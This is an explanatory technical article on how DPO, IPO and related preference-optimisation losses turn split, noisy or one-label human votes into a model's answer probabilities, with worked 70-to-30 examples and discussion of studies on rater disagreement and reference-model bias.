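# How preference-optimisation losses treat majority views, minority views and contradictory labels

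## Preference labels, the reference model and the training losses

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language model training, when the model can already write fluent answers. People compare answers in pairs and label the one they prefer, and training then raises the probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate scoring model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring model. It does this by lowering the loss, a number that is small when the model fits the labels.

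The comparisons do not all agree, because two people may pick different answers to the same question, one person may pick differently on different days, and some labels are mistakes. All of these labels enter the same loss, and the shape of that loss determines how much probability each answer gets. For a split vote on a single question, there is an exact formula for the result.

### Pairs, labels and vote shares

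A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that shows which answer was preferred. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, a developer samples both answers from the same model and a person compares them. Many developers reuse public data instead. Rafailov and colleagues themselves trained on summaries of Reddit posts that another team had collected, and on 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, each ending in two answers and a label. Some datasets record more than which answer was preferred. In MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 pairs, raters could also declare a tie or say whether their preference was slight or significant. The DPO loss doesn't account for the strength of a preference and counts each label as one win for the preferred answer over the other.

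When several people judge the same pair of answers, answer A's vote share is the fraction who prefer it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines this share as a probability over people. Each person's opinion can be fixed, and the only randomness is in who is asked.

Few datasets let anyone calculate a vote share. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that the vast majority either have one rater per pair or include only the aggregated choice. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, planned to compare groups of raters on four datasets but had to drop two. In one, no two people had rated the same item, and the other had averaged scores with no record of who gave them.

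### The reference model and the KL weight

Preference training starts from the reference model, which is usually a language model already trained on examples of good answers. The developer keeps a frozen copy, and the loss measures every change against that copy.

The usual measure of change from the reference model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π_ref(y) the reference model's probability. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the answers that the model in training produces. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. A number β, the KL weight, sets how strongly training penalises this divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.

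They include a penalty because scores learned from comparisons are reliable only for text like the text that people compared, and because the penalty preserves variety. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that without the penalty the best strategy is to put all probability on the highest-scoring answer, however narrow its lead. A view that many people hold can then vanish from the model's output, which is called preference collapse.

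### From the Bradley–Terry model to the DPO loss

To get from comparisons to scores, DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has one score r, and that the difference of two scores fixes the vote share:

share preferring A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give A 50% of the vote. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives it 73% and a gap of 2 gives it 88%, while 100% would take an infinite gap. The gap is the log-odds of the vote share, which is the logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the shares. The assumption is strong because a single score has to stand for everyone's opinion, and no scores can reproduce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

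The derivation of DPO starts from the quantity that RLHF maximises:

average score of the model's answers − β × KL divergence from the reference model

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns it into minimising the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(y)/β. Now define a new distribution:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise then becomes the KL divergence between π and π_opt, minus log Z. The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best model is π_opt, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. A smaller β makes this factor grow faster. If A scores one point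 more than B, β = 0.5 multiplies A's odds over B by about 7, and β = 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it runs over every possible text. The trick in DPO is to make it cancel. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(y) = β × log[π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)] + β × log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences of scores for the same prompt, and log Z is the same for both answers. What remains is

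r(A) − r(B) = β × h(A, B)

h(A, B) = log[π_opt(A)/π_opt(B)] − log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)]

The quantity h is the margin: how much training has raised the log-odds of A over B, relative to the reference model. The score gap has become a statement about the language model's own probabilities. The last step replaces π_opt with the model in training and looks for the model under which the observed labels are most probable. For one label this gives

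DPO loss = −log σ(β × h(chosen, rejected))

and training minimises its average over all labels.

When training starts, the model equals the reference model, every margin h is zero, and every label contributes log 2, about 0.69, to the loss. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with a strength proportional to σ(−β × h). That factor is one half at the start and shrinks as the margin grows, but never reaches zero. A label for the other answer has the opposite effect.

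The rejected answer can remain more probable than the chosen one even when the margin is positive. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a hundred times the probability of the chosen answer. The two become equally probable under the current model only when the margin reaches 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. Chen and colleagues show this dependence on the reference model by splitting the margin into the current model's log-ratio and the reference model's log-ratio. Only the current model's log-ratio can change.

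Much of what holds for DPO also holds for RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues show that the two methods have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model is true, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this still holds when the model is false, provided that best-fitting scores exist. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the two methods can still produce different results.

### The IPO loss

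If every label on a pair favours A, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and no finite margin minimises it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the KL weight then stops working, because the probability of B approaches zero at any value of β. They argue that RLHF suffers less because its separate scoring model never quite reaches the infinite scores that would minimise its loss on such labels. In DPO, a developer can limit the problem by stopping training early. Unanimous labels need not reflect real consensus. If 80% of people prefer A, three random labels will all favour A about half the time, and a pair with one label is always unanimous.

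Their alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO). Where DPO in effect works with the log-odds of the vote share, which have no upper limit, IPO works with the vote share itself, which cannot exceed one. It maximises the average share of comparisons that the model's answers would win, minus the same KL penalty, and it does so without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. For one label the loss is

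IPO loss = (h(chosen, rejected) − 1/(2β))²

The original paper uses τ instead of β and puts an extra factor in front of the loss, which does not change where the minimum is. The loss pulls the margin towards a fixed target of 1/(2β) and penalises margins equally for being above or below it by the same amount. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by about 148, and at β = 1 it is 0.5, which multiplies them by about 1.6.

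The one half in the target is the difference between two answers' win rates. If answers A and B occur equally often in the data and everyone prefers A, then A wins three quarters of the time against a random opponent, because it always beats B and a tie with itself counts as half a win. B wins one quarter of the time. Dividing the difference by β gives the margin.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) compares the two losses by the score gap each one targets. DPO tries to match each pair's own gap, whereas IPO has the same target, β × h = 1/2, for every labelled pair. The IPO target therefore amplifies true gaps smaller than one half and dampens larger ones. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both losses on three answers, with one label for each pair and all labels consistent with a single ranking. DPO ended up giving only the top answer at every KL weight they tried, while IPO stayed near the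 reference model when the weight was large. This was a toy problem with three probabilities to learn and no language model. The constants in these formulas can differ between papers, and Raheja and Pochhi print the IPO loss with a target of β × h = 1, twice the original.

### People, labels and probability

"Minority" can refer to people, labels or probability, and a view can be in the minority in one of these senses but not the others.

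Suppose a fifth of the population prefers answer B to answer A. B's share of the labels depends on how the dataset is made. If three random people judge each pair like this and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, B gets about 10% of the labels, half its share of the population. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that taking the majority vote is standard practice and that the public version of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, leaves out samples with high disagreement.

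The choice of raters also affects the labels. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each MultiPref pair. Jha examined the 2,885 pairs on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, and found that the two groups preferred opposite responses on 9.2% of them. A developer who hired only one group would have recorded no support for the other group's preference on those pairs.

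Most people and most labels can favour an answer that the reference model hardly ever writes, and this is common. Chen and colleagues tested a range of reference models on standard preference datasets and found that the models often gave the rejected answer the higher probability. Length explains some of this, since people tend to choose longer answers and a longer text has a lower probability, but the models still ranked pairs poorly after a correction for length.

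### Why labels conflict

Labels conflict when people have different preferences, when labellers make mistakes, and when preferences form a cycle. When people differ, each label is right for the person who gave it. A label flip is an error by the labeller's own standard, such as a misclick or a failure to notice a false claim that the labeller would have minded. A cycle can occur even if everyone agrees on each pair, because the contradiction appears only across three comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi trace cycles to comparisons in which different attributes dominate, such as accuracy in one and brevity in the next. A dataset with one pair per prompt cannot contain a cycle, because a cycle requires at least three answers to the same prompt.

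Differences of opinion and label flips can look identical in the data. If three labels favour A and one favours B, the odd label might record a dissenting view or a slip, and the DPO loss is the same either way. However, a developer should treat the two cases differently. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. When people are evenly split on whether a poem should rhyme, there is no comparable reason to overrule half of them.

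To find out which kind of conflict is more common, Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, read samples of the pairs on which raters disagreed, and assigned causes, often several to a pair. By this count, most disagreement is a matter of taste or interpretation. The most common cause was how long or detailed an answer should be, which played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, prompts open to more than one reading in 20% and 22%, and errors in 14% and 24%.

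However, the researchers inferred the causes in this count from the texts without asking the raters, and their own agreement on the causes was moderate (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also use "errors" to mean faults in the answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently. They could not detect from the texts whether a rater had clicked the wrong button.

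Asking the same person twice measures labeller error more directly than comparing different people's answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with 10 participants, who repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 68.0% of cases, and in 58.6% of the cases where their first preference had been slight. These figures are rough because the sample is so small, and a changed answer may reflect indifference or a change of mind rather than a mistake. Even so, some of the disagreement between people must be the same kind of inconsistency that occurs within one person.

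### How often raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs, which have four raters each, and in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, which have three to five. They did not count pairs on which every rater declared a tie or had only a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, raters had significant preferences for opposite responses.

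Such figures depend on the number of raters, because each extra rater is another chance for disagreement. Agreement between two raters is easier to compare across datasets, and it varies widely. For summaries of Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues measured 65% in one comparison and 87% in another. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% on 300 prompts with ties allowed. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three raters chose between replies in emotional conversations and agreed 57.6% of the time on average, where random choice would give 50%. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence with four possible labels, all three annotators agreed on 39.18% of samples and all three differed on 8.29%, so any two of them agreed about 57% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. In Jha's analysis, which apparently treats a tie as a third label, the two experts on a MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the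 time.

The spread comes partly from the number of labels on offer and partly from the subject. The difference in quality between the two answers may also matter. The 87% in the study by Rafailov and colleagues came from a comparison in which people preferred one system's summaries only 17% of the time, so the choice was easy. The 65% came from a closer comparison, which split 58% to 42%. Jha looked for the same pattern in MultiPref but found that expert and crowd majorities differed on about half of the pairs whether the two models were closely matched or far apart. But the win rates of the six models in that dataset were all within about 20 percentage points of one another, so even the largest gap was much smaller than the one behind the 87%.

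## One question, two answers and a 70 to 30 vote

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to one question. Seventy prefer A, thirty prefer B, and the developer trains on all 100 labels. The reference model gives the two answers equal probability, so only the labels can make the trained model favour one. If the reference model favoured one answer, its odds would multiply the odds in every result below. A and B can also stand for two families of texts, each expressing one view. The percentages below are shares of the probability that the model gives to A and B together.

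### Where the DPO loss comes to rest

With a 70% vote share for A, the average DPO loss is

−0.7 × log σ(β × h) − 0.3 × log σ(−β × h)

where h is the margin of A over B. Labels for A push the margin up and labels for B push it down. At the start every label pulls with a strength of one half, so the majority wins by 0.35 to 0.15 and the margin grows. As it grows, the model fits the A labels better and the B labels worse. The pull of each A label, σ(−β × h), weakens, while the pull of each B label, σ(β × h), gets stronger. The margin stops growing when each A label pulls with a strength of 0.3 and each B label with a strength of 0.7, because then the two sides balance:

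0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7

At this point σ(β × h) = 0.7, so β × h equals the log-odds of the vote, log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Dividing by β and taking the exponential gives the trained model's odds:

odds of A over B = (share / (1 − share))^(1/β)

This is the two-answer case of a general solution that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive. At β = 1 the odds are 7 to 3, so the model gives A 70% of the time. Giving each answer as often as people prefer it is called preference matching. At β = 0.1, the usual default, the odds are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, so the model gives A 99.98% of the time.

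DPO's score gap is 0.85 at every β, which correctly implies a 70% vote share. But this gap corresponds to a margin of 0.85 at β = 1 and 8.5 at β = 0.1.

Very small majorities can grow in the same way. If 51% of people prefer A, the model gives A about 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. The model gives the majority answer more than 99% of the time once the majority exceeds about 61% at β = 0.1, or just over 51% at β = 0.01.

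These figures apply only once training has converged, and many runs stop earlier. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum. A run that stops early could leave A anywhere between 50% and 99.98%, and the developer can't work out where from β alone.

Developers can also go past the optimum of a single run by repeating the training with the trained model as the new reference model. At β = 1, each round on the same 70 to 30 vote multiplies A's odds by 7/3. A's probability is 70% after one round, 84% after two and 93% after three, so k rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 1/k. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies loops of this kind in which the model also supplies the answers that people compare. It proves that the loop can drive the model to an extreme solution even when preferences follow a consistent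 order, but also identifies settings where the loop converges.

### The IPO optimum

IPO gives every A label a target margin of 1/(2β) and every B label the same target in the opposite direction. The average loss is

0.7 × (h − 1/(2β))² + 0.3 × (h + 1/(2β))²

The minimum is the weighted average of the two targets:

h = (2 × share − 1) / (2β)

At β = 0.1 the targets are 5 and −5, so the margin settles at 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 nats (a nat is a unit of natural logarithm), which gives A a probability of 88%. As in DPO, the margin settles where the pulls from the A and B labels balance, but here each label's pull is proportional to its distance from its own target. The A labels are 3 away and the B labels are 7 away, and 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7.

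| Vote share for A | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% | 50% | 52% | 73% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | >99.99% | 52% | 73% | >99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | >99.99% | 55% | 88% | >99.99% |
| 90% | 90% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 60% | 98% | >99.99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 99.3% | >99.99% |

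IPO appears much gentler than DPO in this table partly because the two losses scale β differently. For close votes, DPO's margin is about four times IPO's at the same β. If the developer lowers IPO's β to 0.025, a 51% vote share gives the majority answer a probability of 60% and a 70% share gives it 99.97%, almost exactly what DPO gives at β = 0.1. A developer who tunes β separately for each loss may therefore get similar results on split votes from both.

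DPO and IPO differ most near unanimity. With these two settings, a 99% vote share leads to a margin of 46 in DPO and about 20 in IPO. At 100%, DPO's margin is infinite while IPO's is exactly 20. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace this to the log-odds in DPO's objective, which give as much weight to a small gain near 100% as to a large gain near 50%. Raising a vote share from 99% to 99.6% increases DPO's margin about as much as raising it from 50% to 70%.

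No value of β makes IPO match every vote share. At β = 0.25 it comes close for narrow majorities, and a 70% share gives the majority answer a probability of 69%. But a 90% share gives it 83%, and unanimous support gives it 88%. DPO at β = 1 matches every share if the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

### One label per pair

Suppose the developer asks one person instead of 100. There is a 70% chance that this person picks A. The pair then counts as unanimous, so DPO's target margin is infinite and A's probability approaches 100% at any β. IPO's target margin is 5 nats at β = 0.1, which gives A a probability of 99.3%. There is a 30% chance that the person picks B, in which case B gets these probabilities instead.

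Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make this overfitting argument against DPO, and they consider the reverse case, where an answer never wins, more common in real data. If an answer appears in one comparison and loses, DPO pushes its probability towards zero at any KL weight. A model can write far more answers than people can label, so many answers in a dataset will appear too rarely to have won even once.

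The separate scoring model in RLHF is not a complete safeguard, because it can fail in the same way. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes how a scoring model's predicted vote shares can drift to 100%, and adds a KL term to the scoring model's loss to keep the best-fitting scores finite.

IPO limits the margin, but it can't recover votes that are missing from the dataset. At β = 0.1, the difference between 99.3% and 100% would hardly show in the model's output. To keep one label from giving an answer more than 70%, a developer would need a β of about 0.6, which would also weaken the effect of every well-supported majority in the dataset.

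*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO's KL penalty also fails, because the labels rarely provide enough constraints to determine a single best model. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show how this can happen. If the model can give three answers but people compare only A and B, the loss fixes the ratio of A's probability to B's but does not constrain the third answer's probability. Their proof that IPO has a unique solution assumes that the comparisons cover every answer the reference model can give, which is never true for a language model. For example, a model that gives A 88% and B 12% has the same IPO loss as one that gives them 0.88% and 0.12% and puts the other 99% on texts that nobody has compared.

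The overfitting argument also assumes that the model can fit each question separately. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 similar questions with one label each, and 70% of the labels favour the same kind of answer. If the model has to use the same margin for all of them, its average loss is the same as for one question with 1,000 labels, and it reaches the 70 to 30 solution. The infinite margins appear only if the model learns to tell the questions apart and memorises each label. Large models can do this, especially over several passes through the data. Stopping early therefore keeps the margins small and also makes the model rely on patterns that many questions share.

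### Keeping the vote count

If a dataset records how many people voted for each answer, the developer can put the count into the loss. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replace each label with an estimated vote share. For v₁ votes against v₂, the estimate is

(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The constant c adds c imaginary votes to each side, which changes the result most when there are few real votes. With c = 1, a vote of 101 to 9 becomes 91%, 15 to 14 becomes 52%, and 14 to 9 becomes 60%. A single label becomes 67% instead of 100%.

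Their DPO variant, VDPO, weights the two possible labels by this estimate. This is the same as training on every vote separately, plus the imaginary ones, except that each pair has the same total weight however many people voted. The IPO variant, VIPO, uses a target of (2 × estimate − 1)/(2β). Both variants always have a finite target. Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, also prevents infinite margins, but it applies the same correction to a landslide and a near tie.

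A finite target can still be extreme. At β = 0.1, which Cho and colleagues used throughout, VDPO turns one label into odds of 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1, which gives the chosen answer 99.9%. A vote of 70 to 30 gives A 99.97%, practically the same as ordinary DPO on all the labels. VIPO changes the target more, giving the chosen answer 84% after one label, compared with 99.3% under IPO.

Cho and colleagues trained two models, with 2.8 and 7 billion parameters, on pairs of Reddit comments. GPT-4-Turbo compared their answers with those of the same models before preference training. On 805 general prompts, the larger model won 33% of comparisons after DPO and 55% after VDPO. DPO had made this model worse, so much of the gain came from avoiding that decline. The larger model won 52% after either IPO or VIPO. For the smaller model, using vote counts raised the win rate on these prompts by about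 one percentage point or less, which is within the margin of error.

In a second dataset, scored by GPT-4, answers that won clearly were shorter on average than those that won narrowly. VDPO produced answers about half as long as DPO's, which suggests that the clear winners did influence it more. In the larger model, DPO's implied score gap kept growing during training while VDPO's levelled off.

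The vote counts in these tests are rough substitutes for a poll. A Reddit comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes plus one, and a reader can upvote both comments in a pair or neither. For the second dataset, Cho and colleagues used GPT-4's scores instead of human votes, taking 2 to the power of each score as the number of votes. A one-point lead therefore becomes a vote share of about two thirds.

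The choice of c raises further doubts. Cho and colleagues compared five values on the same general prompts they used for the main results and kept the best one. Lowering c from 1 to 0.3 reduced the smaller model's win rate from 57% to 49%. That change in c hardly affects the estimate for pairs with many votes, so results may vary between runs by more than the reported error of 1.5 points. The tests also measured only which answers GPT-4-Turbo preferred, so they don't show whether VDPO or VIPO gives minority answers more often.

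### Five ways to turn ratings into pairs

A developer with several ratings for each answer must decide how to handle disagreements before applying any loss. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared five options in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for qualities such as toxicity. The 1,761 answers had an average of about three raters each, and the raters disagreed in 85% of cases.

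The researchers built five datasets from the toxicity ratings, paired better-rated answers with worse-rated ones, and used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in this score compared with the untrained models.

| How the developer handles disagreement | Change in toxicity |
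|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Keep the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But the five datasets also differ in size. Keeping every rating leaves 5,475 ratings, while a majority vote leaves at most 1,761, one for each answer. Only about 15% of answers had unanimous ratings, so the method that kept only those probably had fewer than 300 answers. Its poor result may be due more to the small amount of data than to the requirement for consensus.

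The averaged ratings are better evidence for their conclusion. Averaging leaves one rating per answer, as majority voting does, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating and clearly better than majority voting. If two people found an answer harmless and one found it very toxic, its average differs from that of an answer all three found harmless, but the majority vote is the same for both. The averaged dataset may still have produced a different number of training pairs, since two answers with the same rating can't form one.

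Keeping every rating worked best, although the formula for the split vote implies the opposite. If most raters agree on which of two answers is less toxic, keeping the dissenting labels gives DPO a finite optimal margin, whereas majority voting gives it an infinite one. Majority voting should therefore push harder against toxic answers at the optimum. The result suggests that the runs stopped well before the optimum. At that stage, the number and variety of pairs matter more than the optimal margin.

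The study also doesn't measure how well the minority's view survived. Each participant rated five randomly drawn answers, so the two answers in a pair mostly had different raters, and few people can have compared them directly. The researchers tested the trained models with deterministic sampling, under which a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so an answer with 30% of the probability would never appear. They also counted less toxicity as better, even where some raters saw nothing wrong with an answer.

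### When 70 to 30 is the right target

Preference matching makes most sense for questions of taste or value to which the model will give many answers. If 70% of people like rhyming poems and 30% prefer free verse, a model that writes only rhymes misrepresents their preferences and gives its users less variety. Ali and colleagues cite a framework by Kraus and Kroll (2025) that makes a similar distinction and recommends preserving disagreement on tasks that involve personal values.

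However, matching the vote split gives fewer people, on average, the answer they prefer. Suppose one of the 100 voters, chosen at random, asks the model the question. If the model always answers A, this person has a 70% chance of getting their preferred answer. If it answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the chance falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Each A supporter's chance drops from 100% to 70%, and each B supporter's rises from zero to 30%. A developer who wants to please as many people as possible would choose A every time. The case for matching therefore depends on fairness or variety, since matching lowers average satisfaction.

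A model can avoid some of this trade-off by doing more than choosing between A and B at random. Ali and colleagues summarise proposals by Sorensen and colleagues (2024), which include matching a population's distribution, producing several reasonable responses, and letting the user steer the model towards a perspective. Someone who asks for a poem can say whether it should rhyme. On a contested moral question, one answer can explain both positions, so chance doesn't decide which one the user sees.

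On factual questions, a 70 to 30 split is a poor target. If 70% of raters choose the correct date of a battle, a model that matches the split gives a wrong date three times in ten. DPO with a small β does better because it suppresses the minority answer. But if 70% of raters share a misconception, DPO with β = 0.1 raises its probability to 99.98%, while matching would leave the correct answer at 30%. Neither option is acceptable. The vote share measures how many raters believe an answer rather than whether it is true, so the developer needs labels from people who have checked the answer.

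Even on matters of taste, the recorded share may not be the right number to match. The raters may differ from the people who will use the model, and some of the 30 labels may be mistakes. If raters mark the wrong answer one time in ten, a 70% share of the labels for A means that 75% of the raters actually prefer A.

A DPO run normally uses one β for the whole dataset, so lowering it to settle factual questions also erases minority answers on questions of taste. A developer can instead train at β = 1 and select labels by type of question. For factual questions, the developer keeps only verified labels. These all favour the correct answer, so training pushes its probability towards 100%. For questions of taste, the developer keeps every vote, and the model's probability for each answer settles at its vote share.

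The shares in the model's output also depend on the sampling temperature, a setting in most systems that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before it picks an answer. Applied to whole answers, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds and raises A's share from 70% to 84%, just as halving β would. A temperature of zero gives A every time.

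## When the starting model already favours the minority's answer

The results for the 70 to 30 vote apply to a reference model that gives both answers equal probability. Suppose instead that it gives A, the majority's answer, 10% and B 90%. DPO and IPO both measure change from this starting point, so the trained model can keep part of the lean towards B.

### The optimum with an unequal reference

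The votes fix the margin, and the margin multiplies whatever odds the reference model already had. For DPO this gives

odds of A over B = reference odds × (share / (1 − share))^(1/β)

Chen and colleagues derive this formula for both DPO and RLHF, assuming the Bradley–Terry model and perfect optimisation. In the example, the reference model's odds of giving A are 1 to 9. At β = 1 the vote multiplies these odds by 7/3, so the trained model gives A 21% of the time. At β = 0.1 the vote multiplies them by about 4,800, and the trained model gives A 99.8% of the time. IPO at β = 0.1 has a margin of 2 nats, which multiplies the odds by 7.4, so the trained model gives A 45% of the time.

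The table shows the trained model's probability for A after the same 70 to 30 vote, for several reference models.

| Reference model's probability for A | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% | 88% |
| 30% | 50% | 99.95% | 76% |
| 10% | 21% | 99.8% | 45% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 98% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 83% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 32% | 0.07% |

DPO trains the model to favour the majority's answer, A, over the minority's, B, only if the log-odds of the vote for A exceed β times the reference model's log-odds for B. With a 70% vote for A and β = 1, the reference model must give A a probability above 30%, which is B's share of the vote. With β = 0.1, anything above about 0.02% is enough. Under IPO with β = 0.1, the threshold is about 12%.

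When the reference model favoured neither answer, β = 1 reproduced the vote. With this reference model, β = 1 leaves the majority's answer badly underrepresented, while β = 0.1 still nearly eliminates the minority's answer. A β of about 0.28 would give A 70%, but only for this vote and this reference model.

### Leans of tens of nats

A 90% to 10% preference corresponds to log-odds of only 2.2 nats. The log-probabilities of two whole responses can differ by far more, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If each token has a probability of one half on average, an answer that is 29 tokens longer than another is roughly 500 million times less probable, a difference of about 20 nats.

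With DPO at β = 0.1, a 70% vote shifts the log-probability ratio by 8.5 nats towards the majority's text. If the reference model favours the minority's text by 20 nats, 11.5 nats of that lean remain, and the trained model still gives the minority's text about 100,000 times the probability of the majority's. Reversing the order would take a vote share above 88%, or a β below about 0.042. IPO at β = 0.1 can't reverse it even with unanimous votes, because it shifts the ratio by at most 5 nats. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever the reference model's lean is greater than 1/(2β), a model with an IPO loss of zero still ranks the pair wrongly.

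However, a 20-nat lean between two texts doesn't imply a 20-nat lean between two views. People can word a view in millions of ways, and the view's probability is the sum over all of them. A reference model might express view A in 10% of its answers and view B in the rest, even though any particular long text for A is extremely improbable. If training raises every text for A by 8.5 nats relative to every text for B, the odds between the views also rise by 8.5 nats. View A then ends up at 99.8%, while one long text for A can remain far less probable than one short text for B. The formula doesn't determine how evenly a real model spreads the margin over wordings that nobody labelled. Measurements on pairs of individual texts can therefore show a large failure even when the balance of views has shifted as intended.

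### How often training reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues' 2024 paper is about such pairs. They measure ranking accuracy, the proportion of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the other one. They also calculate how far the DPO loss has to fall before the ranking becomes correct. If the reference model leans towards the rejected answer by c nats, the loss on that label must reach

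−log σ(β × c)

or less. Training starts at 0.693. With a lean of 20 nats and β = 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.127. With a lean of 50 nats it has to fall to 0.007. A developer who watches only the loss could see it drop by more than three quarters without a single badly ranked pair changing order.

A split vote can make that target unreachable. At the DPO optimum, a label for A has a loss of −log(A's share of the vote), which is 0.357 when the share is 70%. The loss falls to 0.127 only when the share reaches 88%, the same threshold as before. Lowering β to 0.01 raises the target loss to 0.598, but the model still has to move 20 nats to reach it.

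To compare real models with the optimum, Chen and colleagues took pairs from AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several human judgements per pair, and put the vote shares and the reference models' probabilities into the formula. They tested four open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Zephyr and Tulu 2, trained with DPO, and the chat versions of Gemma and Llama 2. At the median of the KL weights they tried, perfect training would have ranked 93% to 99% of pairs correctly, but the actual models ranked only 40% to 42% correctly. With a correction for length, the models ranked 53% or 54% correctly, compared with 73% under perfect training for Gemma and 97% or 98% for the others.

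The ideal figures are so high that, at the optimum, the votes would usually outweigh the reference model's lean. The models evidently stopped far short of that optimum. Chen and colleagues observed this directly when they trained three models on Anthropic's dialogues. In the run they describe in most detail, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had changed order by the time the held-out loss was lowest. Training had mostly widened the margins on pairs already in the right order. Many more pairs changed order later, but only after the model had begun to overfit.

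Each pair in these dialogues has only one label, so training to full convergence would override any finite preference in the starting model. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) attribute the reference model's remaining influence, when the data is like this, to early stopping and other limits on training.

### Why the KL penalty preserves the lean

Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because the 21% result at β = 1 is a true optimum. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace this kind of result to the KL penalty. They find that a model trained with RLHF misrepresents people's preferences even when the scoring model reflects them perfectly.

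The reason becomes clear when the penalty is split in two:

−KL divergence = average of −log π(y) + average of log π_ref(y)

The average of −log π(y) is the model's entropy, which is larger when the model spreads its probability over more answers. The average of log π_ref(y) is a bonus for answers that the reference model already favoured. In the example, this term is −2.3 for A and −0.1 for B, so at β = 1 B has a bonus of 2.2 points over A. A's lead in the votes adds only 0.85 points, which leaves B ahead by 1.35 and gives A a probability of 21%.

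Lowering β to 0.1 shrinks B's bonus to 0.22 points, less than A's lead. But β also scales the entropy term, and only that term keeps the losing answer's probability above zero, so A gets nearly all the probability. No value of β removes the bonus without also weakening the entropy term.

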